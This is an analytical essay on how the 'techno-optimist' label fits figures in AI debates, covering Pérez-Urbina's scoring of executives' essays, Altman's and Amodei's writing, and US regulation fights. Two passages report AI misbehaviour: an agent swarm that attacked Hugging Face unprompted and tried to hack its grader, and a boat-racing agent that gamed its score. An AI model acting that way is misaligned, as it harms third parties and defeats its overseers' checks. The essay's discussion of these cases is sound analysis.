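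Their hopes don't show that their warning is false. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doesn't think anybody is close to building one. Torres also thinks control is impossible, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares keeping a self-rewriting system permanently safe to building a perpetual motion machine. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem has a solution in principle, so they want a ban that lasts until researchers find it.

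In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the charge. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech but seldom mention it, though a medieval peasant would notice at once.

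Brennan objects that Torres attributes the assumptions behind a conversation to everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets. Brennan also thinks much of the disagreement is about facts. Whatever a person's philosophy, whether she worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether she believes AI may kill everyone within 30 years. Buying malaria nets and predicting the end of the world are also very different activities, even if the same people sometimes do both.

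Brennan's closing attack on Torres's own vision is less persuasive. Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan replies that premature babies depend on ventilators and that only half of all children used to reach the age of 15. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated the point, but even if Torres meant it literally, being wrong about ventilators would not make Torres wrong about Yudkowsky. Brennan's complaint that a ban on AI would require the threat of force is stronger, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's ban, and he has openly accepted the need for force.

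Scholars still disagree about whether to lump these groups together. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the TESCREAL critique to the AI safety movement and argues that the movement's promise to save "humanity" leaves out Black people. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the futures that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR imagine and treats them as separate visions. In MIRI's, AI is a danger that governments must contain; in Andreessen's, it is a source of growth that they must release; and in DAIR's, it is a technology that communities can reshape or refuse.

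The better way to apply the label "techno-optimist" depends on what a person wants to predict. If engineers could one day prove that a superintelligence would stay under control, Andreessen, Yudkowsky and Soares would want to build it, and Torres would still oppose it. Until then, Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building one, and Andreessen wants governments not to interfere.

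## What the essays of AI investors and executives say, measured

Torres's case that doomers and accelerationists share an ideology relies heavily on quotations, and a critic who chooses the quotations can make almost any writer look extreme. To avoid this problem, Héctor Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, set rules for choosing essays by powerful people in AI, classified the sentences, and gave each essay two scores.

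He began with an "AI executive elite" of 19 people: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five partners in venture capital firms. Most of them ran one of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI model market, or a large investment firm that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic. He added the chief executive and chief technology officer of the chipmaker Nvidia, and also Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk because of their influence.

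He then looked for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters by these people about what technology does to society, each at least 750 words long and published since 2017. He found 32 and kept 14, two each by the seven people who had written most on the subject. Four are executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The other three are the investors Vinod Khosla, Hemant Taneja and Marc Andreessen. Andreessen's two texts are his manifesto and his essay of June 2023.

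### The Techno-Supremacy Doctrine

Pérez-Urbina was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology as the superior way to deal with complex social problems. He assembled it from the work of four earlier critics, each of whom supplied one part:

- **Tech Goggles:** seeing social problems mainly as technical ones, for example by reducing fairness to a number.
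- **Solutionism,** in Morozov's critical sense: expecting a single fix for a complicated problem, such as AI tutors for unequal schools.
- **Techno-Chauvinism:** believing that technology is the best answer to any problem, whatever the circumstances.
- **Cult of Technology:** an almost religious confidence in what present or future machines can do.

He thinks the parts reinforce one another. Suppose a school official decides that poor exam results are a technical problem. She buys an AI tutor, defends it as better than hiring teachers, and takes any improvement as proof of what technology can do. She is then more likely to see the next problem as a technical one too.

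This is a much stronger belief than techno-optimism as Danaher or Königs defines it. Someone can expect technology to do far more good than harm and still think that bad schools mostly need better teachers.

### How he scored an essay

Pérez-Urbina read each essay sentence by sentence and marked the sentences with codes. Twelve codes mark sentences that express the doctrine, three for each of its parts, and each code has an opposite for sentences that contradict the doctrine. Ten more describe how an author responds to a concern about AI, for example by admitting it, arguing against it, dismissing it or proposing a remedy. He gives the invented sentence "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" two codes, one for treating technology as the driver of progress and one for promising a utopian future.

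He counted the codes per 1,000 words so that long essays wouldn't score higher for their length. He gave double weight to the codes he considered most central or most forceful. Promising a utopia counted double, for example, while overemphasising efficiency counted once. Dismissing a concern or offering a technical remedy added two points in favour of the doctrine. Admitting a risk added one point against it, and proposing a remedy that wasn't mainly technical added two points against it.

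The totals for and against the doctrine ("pro" and "anti") give the two scores:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

In his worked example, a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress, each with a weight of 2, and four that overemphasise efficiency, each with a weight of 1. That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, which contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Responses to concerns add 2 points where they support the doctrine, for a pro total of 10. Direct contradictions of the doctrine contribute 1 point and critical responses 4, for an anti total of 5. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ (10 + 5) ≈ 0.33.

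Balance runs from 0, for an essay that is entirely on one side, to 0.5, for one that is evenly divided. Two more invented essays show why he needed both scores:

| Essay | Pro | Anti | Adherence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Urbina's example | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| An essay with no doubts | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| An essay full of argument | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.43 |

All three lean equally towards the doctrine, but only one never mentions a drawback. Pérez-Urbina uses the scores as a guide to which passages deserve a close reading and doesn't claim that they measure anyone's private beliefs.

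### Utopian promises and admitted risks

The typical essay leaned moderately towards the doctrine and was fairly one-sided, but the essays varied widely. Andreessen's two were at one extreme, enthusiastic and one-sided. Amodei's November 2023 remarks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches the company's safety precautions to the dangers of its models, were at the other. Khosla's 2017 essay and Pichai's 2020 article in favour of regulating AI were close to the middle.

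Authors most often expressed the doctrine by promising a nearly utopian future and describing technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. They did both in ten of the 14 essays. The main example is Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), which describes history as thousands of years of discovery that led to computer chips and then to AI, and promises that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Pérez-Urbina argues that the combination is persuasive because it makes AI look like both the natural result of human effort and a benefit to everybody. People who urge caution then seem to be against progress.

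Pérez-Urbina's close reading is sometimes unfair to Altman, though. Altman wrote that lives "can" be better, and he called his account of history "narrow". Pérez-Urbina notices both qualifications but still reads the sentence about better lives as a claim that the improvement is inevitable or highly likely.

The second main finding is that in 13 of the 14 essays, the author admitted a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which he acknowledged no concerns. Taneja, for example, warned in 2022 that a biased or rogue AI could do rapidly growing damage, while arguing that companies whose technology does good will also win in the market. Pérez-Urbina calls the habit of admitting a risk and then offering a technical fix "particularly insidious", because readers who see it often enough will come to think that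 more technology is the natural answer to the harm technology does.

But the 13 essays include Amodei's 2023 remarks, which Pérez-Urbina scored as the most critical. Because the pattern appears in both the most and the least enthusiastic essays, it can't show which authors take risk seriously. It is also how most people write about problems, since an author who admits a danger usually goes on to say what should happen next. It would be more informative to know how often the essays offered only a technical remedy.

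Adherence rose between the earlier and the later essay for five of the seven authors, and for four of those five the later essay was also less balanced. Pichai went from a mildly critical article in 2020 to a strongly favourable one in 2025, and Khosla made a similar change between 2017 and 2024. Pérez-Urbina suggests several causes, including rapid technical progress, heavy investment in AI, competition with China, and a reaction against the warnings that dominated public debate in early 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful systems, and 18 of the 19 executives and investors he studied didn't sign it.

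### Benign Techno-Optimism

Two of the essays, Suleyman's "Containment for AI" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", both from 2024, do not fit the doctrine well. Pérez-Urbina calls their outlook Benign Techno-Optimism. Suleyman and Amodei promise something close to utopia and credit technology with almost magical powers, but they also deny that progress is inevitable and propose remedies that aren't mainly technical. Suleyman, for example, wants "technical, cultural, legal, and political mechanisms" to keep AI under society's control.

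Amodei's hopes were at least as large as Altman's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) summed up his earlier writing on AI's benefits by saying that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and "usher in a renaissance of democracy and freedom". Altman had opened *The Intelligence Age* by promising things that would have "seemed like magic to our grandparents".

The two men differed more over what could go wrong. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports that Altman warned of wars over AI, and of AI becoming a tool for the rich, if computing power stayed scarce. His remedy was to make computing power cheaper, which means building more of the technology. That may well be the right way to address scarcity, but it doesn't address the risk of an AI system that is dangerous because it is powerful.

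Pérez-Urbina distinguishes the doctrine from benign techno-optimism mainly by who is in control. Believers in the doctrine think technology drives progress by itself and society has to adapt to it, while benign techno-optimists think people have to steer technology with laws, institutions and values. The benign view is very close to the modest optimism that Danaher defends and to the active form of Noah Smith's optimism.

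Pérez-Urbina is inconsistent about whether this outlook belongs to the doctrine. He introduces it as "a particular incarnation" of the doctrine but later gives it as an example of writing that is "truly" against the doctrine. If the outlook belongs to the doctrine, a large promise is already a fault, but if it opposes the doctrine, a large promise does little harm as long as the author also asks for rules.

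Pérez-Urbina's hesitation may come from his stated worry that Benign Techno-Optimism could work as a "strategic shield", with reasonable-sounding essays about responsibility deflecting more radical criticism and leaving AI companies in charge of designing their own oversight. The scores can't show whether an executive is sincere, because a calculating one could publish the same essay. He therefore recommends comparing what executives write with what their companies do.

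### How far to trust the scores

Pérez-Urbina did all the coding himself. Many of his codes require judging whether an author is "excessive" or "unquestioning", and another reader might judge differently. Researchers usually check this by having a second person code the same texts independently and reporting how often the two agree. He published his codes and formulas, so someone else could repeat the coding. He also declared his position, describing himself as "a concerned techno-optimist" and his paper as an argument against the doctrine.

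An essay's adherence also depends on the weights. Suppose an essay has three utopian promises and five admissions of risk per 1,000 words. With his weights, its adherence is 3 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 1, so it leans towards the doctrine. If every code counted once, its adherence would be 3 − 5 = −2, and it would lean against the doctrine. The most extreme essays would probably stay at their ends of the scale under any sensible weights, but those near the middle could easily change sides.

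A deeper problem is that he defines the doctrine as *excessive* trust in technology but counts favourable statements whether or not they are true. The statement that vaccines are the main reason fewer children die of measles would probably raise an author's score. Any argument against a concern about AI also raises it, even if the argument is correct. Someone who thinks cleaner air is the best defence against pandemics would raise her score by recommending filters, because they are a technical remedy. A high score therefore shows that an author is enthusiastic about technology, but not that the enthusiasm is excessive. That depends on facts about the technology, which counting sentences cannot establish, yet the doctrine's hostile name encourages readers to assume that the enthusiasm is excessive.

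The evidence for change over time is weak. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later essay, but if each were equally likely to score higher or lower, at least five would score higher about 23 percent of the time. Only Khosla and Pichai have one essay from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and one from after it. Altman's two essays are two months apart. Amodei's 2023 remarks had the lowest score of all, so his score must have risen, but he was explaining a safety policy in 2023 and describing AI's benefits in 2024, and the change of topic could explain the rise.

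Pérez-Urbina supports his account of the change by noting that four of the five essays with the most Cult of Technology came after ChatGPT, as did four of the top five for Tech Goggles and for brushing concerns aside. But ten of the 14 essays came after ChatGPT, so five picked at random would include four or more recent ones about 55 percent of the time. The result for Solutionism is a little stronger, since all five essays were recent, which would happen by chance about 13 percent of the time.

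The study also leaves out some of the most influential people in AI. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published nothing that qualified, because Pérez-Urbina excluded short posts and most spoken material. He doesn't explain the absence of Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. The findings therefore describe executives and investors who write long essays, and they may be more reflective, or more eager to persuade, than those who don't.

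### Altman after "The Intelligence Age"

Pérez-Urbina gathered his texts in March 2025, and both Altman and Amodei have written a good deal since. In 2024, Altman said that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). By June 2025, he thought humanity was close to building it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "scientific progress is the biggest driver of overall progress" and predicted that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He added that with those two things, "and good governance", which he mentioned only in brackets, people could in theory have anything else.

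Pérez-Urbina would probably find plenty of the doctrine in this essay, but Altman also writes more about danger than Pérez-Urbina's account of "The Intelligence Age" suggests. Altman says that whole classes of jobs will disappear. He wants researchers to solve the alignment problem before anyone distributes superintelligence widely, and he gives social media as an example of misalignment because its algorithms exploit people's short-term wishes at the expense of their long-term ones. After that, he wants superintelligence to be cheap and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. He also correctly predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems capable of original insights.

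Altman sells AI, and even sympathetic readers took that into account. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and said readers should treat the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform.

In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) again predicted flourishing "at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", but added that "this outcome is not guaranteed". Such a qualification separates Benign Techno-Optimism from the doctrine. But under one of the five principles, adaptability, OpenAI reserves the right to change course. The Decoder points out that Altman's own example is that the company may one day have to give people less power in exchange for more resilience. OpenAI can keep a principle like that whatever it does, so outsiders can learn little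 from it about what the company will do.

In July 2026 Altman said he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, for the first time in more than a decade that he had thought about "what is the next thing", according to Fortune (2026). Three months later he was discussing with his staff who should control it. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026), a Chinese article based on that report, describes them:

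- An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would check the most advanced AI systems.
- The leading AI companies would merge.
- One company would get so far ahead that it could stop all the others.

Altman leaned towards the international agency and opposed the single dominant company. He also said that OpenAI couldn't let itself fall behind its competitors while everyone waited for an agreement. So he wants somebody to be able to slow the race, but he won't slow down alone. His position is consistent, since a company that stops by itself may only let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company reasons this way, none will slow down until a government makes them all do it.

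### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei moved much further in 2026. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, about AI's risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay was more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings. In another 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

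By September Amodei wanted AI to slow down as well, and he gave two reasons in "We Must Pace the Frontier". The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which could make their abilities grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

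Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Pérez-Urbina treats executives' missing signatures on the Future of Life Institute's letter as a sign that they disagreed with the concern for safety, but Amodei's explanation shows that a person could share the concern and still think the letter came too early.

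In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern it, and that the right choices could make it very small. This makes him an active optimist in Smith's sense.

He still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and everyone would lose the benefits. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Four of the five mainly concern rules and inspection, and the testing is partly technical. Pérez-Urbina would presumably count most of them as non-technical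 remedies.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei always begins with AI's great potential and simply asserts that things will go well if everybody does their job. The same complaint applies to Benign Techno-Optimism in general, because an author can deny that progress is automatic and still give no reason to think people will steer it well.

### The training delay

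In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reported the news on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the details in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

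Readers can compare this action by the company with what its chief executive wrote. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up almost half of it. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, added that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer.

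In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The six-week delay is between 6 and 12 percent of that. Outsiders also can't easily tell when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, or whether it will make up the lost time later. Evaluators with access to the company's internal plans could check both, which is a good argument for Amodei's proposal to give them that access.

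In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't slow down for that long by itself without losing its lead. Lifland and his colleagues therefore want to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could. They and Amodei differ mostly about how much time researchers need.

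### Whether the optimism is a shield

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a review of Amodei's September essay, raises a worry close to Pérez-Urbina's about a shield. Dave Karpf, who had rewritten Smith's optimism in the voice of a pessimist, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasted of a possible market of $30 trillion. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and thinks people should take Amodei seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Altman and Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which may show that it is sensible or that it doesn't threaten them much.

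Amodei would answer that he is asking for laws, and that a company that wanted only to protect itself would have little reason to invite governments to limit its speed. This is a fair reply, but companies can also gain from laws they help write, which was Andreessen's complaint about "bootleggers". Andreessen and Pérez-Urbina disagree about almost everything else, but both suspect that talk of responsibility can benefit companies already in the lead.

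Huxiu describes a plan by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to set up a standards body for advanced AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The companies have been arguing about whether it should test models itself or leave the tests to others. If they choose the tests and the testers, they will have designed their own oversight, however sincere their essays are. But the body could be useful if a government can overrule the companies, because they know more about their models than any regulator does.

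Pérez-Urbina also suggests checking whether executives who call for responsible AI lobby for it. An executive risks almost nothing by praising regulation in an essay, but his company has to take a position once legislators write a bill with penalties in it.

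## The label in fights over AI regulation

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a bill requiring the largest AI developers in California to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that month. In October Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, published his speech "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", and the White House's chief adviser on AI publicly attacked it. Both men expected a great deal from AI, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic's warnings were honest and whom new rules would help.

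### Clark's speech and Sacks's reply

Clark compares humanity to a child who sees threatening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds only clothes piled on a chair. He says that with AI, the light shows a "real and mysterious creature". He complains that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a machine. He doesn't claim that AI systems are conscious, and says his policy ideas don't depend on whether they are.

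Clark is a technology optimist in his own sense of the term, because he expects that people can build AGI. He also expects them to make AI work for them, though he isn't certain.

Clark's fear comes partly from an AI system that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The system had learned to play a boat-racing game. Hitting certain targets raised its score, so it drove the boat in circles to hit them, repeatedly set it on fire, and never finished the race. Clark thinks chatbot training has the same flaw, because developers reward the chatbot for something that only resembles being helpful. He also saw AI systems beginning to write parts of the software behind their successors, and couldn't rule out that a later system would want a say in its own design.

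His proposals were mild by comparison. He urged the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, and he wanted the industry to listen more to unions, social groups and religious leaders. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and that there would surely be some crisis, which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to use one.

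On 14 October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to their own advantage. A rule that costs every AI company $2 million a year would take 20 percent of the revenue of a startup with sales of $10 million, but only 0.04 percent for a company with sales of $5 billion. The large company might welcome the rule because it hurts smaller rivals more.

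Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that, a week after Sacks's post, Amodei rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Amodei pointed out that SB 53 spares companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

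That exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, since in the example above only the large company would pay the $2 million. It is a less complete answer to objections about state laws in general, because a young company might have to follow different rules in many states, and not all of those states would exempt it.

The charge of fear-mongering is harder to support. Clark wrote about the boat more than four years before Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent the worry to protect the company. He could still be wrong about the danger. He could also sincerely support rules that Anthropic profits from, which would make him both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Andreessen's terms.

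### How journalists and researchers sort people

Clark is hard to classify. In May 2025, the notes to the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* contrasted his forecast of 3 to 5 percent economic growth with the 20 to 30 percent "touted by techno-optimists". Ten years of 4 percent growth would make an economy about one and a half times as large, while 25 percent growth would make it more than nine times as large. His growth forecast was too low for him to count as an optimist in May, but he counted as one in October because he expected AGI. *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) introduced the speech by describing two camps, the doomers who think dangerous AGI is close and the "effective accelerators" who want to press ahead. Clark shares the doomers' fear but helps run a company that is pressing ahead.

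eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) is a guide to the camps that the news agency AFP published in September 2026. Its doomers include Amodei, Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Among its accelerationists are Andreessen, Sacks, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. The guide places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle.

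Each camp in the guide includes people who disagree widely. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Amodei sells some of the most advanced AI in the world and opposes a full stop. The guide lists LeCun as an accelerationist because he thinks the fear of extinction is overblown, and Tan because he thinks safety rules would crush small companies. A person could accept one of those claims and reject the other. The guide also has no group for people who worry mainly about discrimination, surveillance or working conditions.

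Eleven days later, National Public Radio published its own guide, McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). It describes many competing voices rather than two sides, and profiles Timnit Gebru and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, among others. That description is more accurate, though readers can still learn little from a longer list of factions about which of them would support a given law.

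*PRISM* (Diamond, 2025) proposes a method for making AI systems weigh several moral outlooks, and an appendix applies it to three groups in the AI debate. One is the "Accelerationist Techno-Optimist", who wants technology to advance rapidly, thinks the benefits far outweigh the risks, and considers existential threats negligible or solvable through more innovation. Because Diamond combines the two labels, his grouping has no place for optimists who want to slow AI down, such as Edith the pharmacist, or for those like Buterin who would speed up some technologies and hold back others.

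Diamond also estimates how much each outlook contributes to a group's thinking. Three of his seven outlooks show the pattern:

| Group | Rational | Emotional | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist Techno-Optimist | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Hard "Doomer" | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Near-Term Social Harms | 20% | 25% | 10% |

He chose these weights himself to illustrate the method, so they reflect his impression of the groups. They could easily mislead a reader into thinking researchers have found optimists more rational than their critics. Andreessen's manifesto is a poor example of unemotional reasoning, since it includes an accusation of murder.

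The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues studied news about AI and proposed four narratives, which the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises. One warns of existential risk, one supports effective accelerationism, one focuses on present harms such as deepfakes, and one, called "balanced risks", calls for rules on both present and future dangers. The last narrative improves on a two-sided scheme because it covers people who worry about both deepfakes and extinction.

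But the accelerationist narrative includes the belief that the risks are minimal, so someone who is terrified of AI but wants her own country to build it before a rival does would fit none of the four narratives. Three of the four are about kinds of risk, so holding one doesn't show whether a person expects AI to do more good than harm. Anthis and colleagues avoid fixed groups for a similar reason. They map the debates that cut across such narratives, and expect the narratives to emerge, change and fade.

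*The Stories We Govern By* relies on a single text for each of its three groups, so Andreessen's manifesto represents all accelerationists. The paper argues that all three groups narrow the choice of policies by treating the future as fixed, and that some critics of present harms think reform is futile. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's observation that these critics helped shape the European Union's AI Act.

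Some positions fit neither camp. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Clark would say they underestimate AI. They are pessimists by his definition if they doubt that AGI is coming, yet they are calmer about AI than he is. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch blames both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism for weak thinking about regulation, and wants governments to concentrate on who is accountable for AI systems.

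Many of these schemes treat people who fear extinction and people who worry about present harms as rivals for public attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with survey experiments in which people read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Organisations focused on each concern may still compete for money and airtime.

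### California's SB 1047

In 2024 people had to take a position on an actual bill, California's SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost when a smaller one might be just as dangerous in the wrong setting.

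Optimists about technology took opposite sides:

| Optimist | What they hope for or believe | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's firm | Abundance through faster technology | Opposed | It would burden startups and people who publish open models |
| Dean Ball | Technology has been overwhelmingly good | Opposed | Developers would have to answer for what others did with general-purpose models |
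| Altman's OpenAI | Better lives for everyone through AI | Opposed | It would slow innovation, and such rules should be federal |
| Amodei's Anthropic | Cures for most major diseases | Cautious support after amendments | Its benefits probably outweighed its costs |

A legislator who knew only that all four were optimistic about AI could not have predicted which one would support the bill. The opponents objected over who would pay, who would be liable, and which government should make the rules. They could hold these objections without believing that technology's benefits are automatic.

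SB 1047 also tests Sacks's theory that large AI companies want regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals. If he is right, they should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and Anthropic supported it only after lawmakers had weakened it. Anthropic may have had a commercial reason for its support, since a reputation for safety attracts cautious customers. But all four companies would have had to obey the same rules, so the cost of compliance can't explain why Anthropic reached a different conclusion.

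People's estimates of the danger better predicted whether they supported SB 1047. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio, who fear that AI could cause human extinction, supported the bill, while LeCun, who dismisses that fear, opposed it. Musk, who has long warned of the danger, supported the bill even though it could have affected his own AI company.

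Risk estimates don't determine everyone's position, because a person can think the danger is serious and still think the bill is badly written. Newsom objected that the rules might not cover some dangerous models, which is as much a reason to pass a broader law as to pass none.

### The attempt to override state laws

After the veto, California passed the narrower SB 53, and the argument turned to whether states should regulate AI at all. A federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject is said to preempt them. By December 2026, a year after the attempt to preempt state AI laws began, it had not produced a statute.

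Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the main federal steps to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge these laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

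EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to the public. No court had decided by then whether the president or the FTC has that power.

Musk's position on Colorado's original law can be consistent with his earlier support for SB 1047, because the two measures addressed different risks. The Colorado law was mainly about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, while SB 1047 was about catastrophes. Someone can think that AI might kill everyone and still consider rules about hiring software a waste of effort. The labels "for regulation" and "against regulation" therefore have some of the same problems as "optimist" and "pessimist".

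In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a narrower draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

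The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to manage catastrophic risks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. In return, states could not impose new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. Obernolte told Ripon Advance (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules, and keep the United States ahead in AI. He uses arguments from both people who want faster AI development and people who fear disaster, and his bill gives something to each group.

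In November Trahan called instead for a "floor", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Suppose the federal law gives a company 15 days to report an incident, while one state allows 3 days and another allows 30. A full override would apply the federal deadline in both states, but a floor would apply it only in the second, because the first state's deadline is more protective. If a state demands faster reports but fewer audits, it is harder to say which law is more protective, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide.

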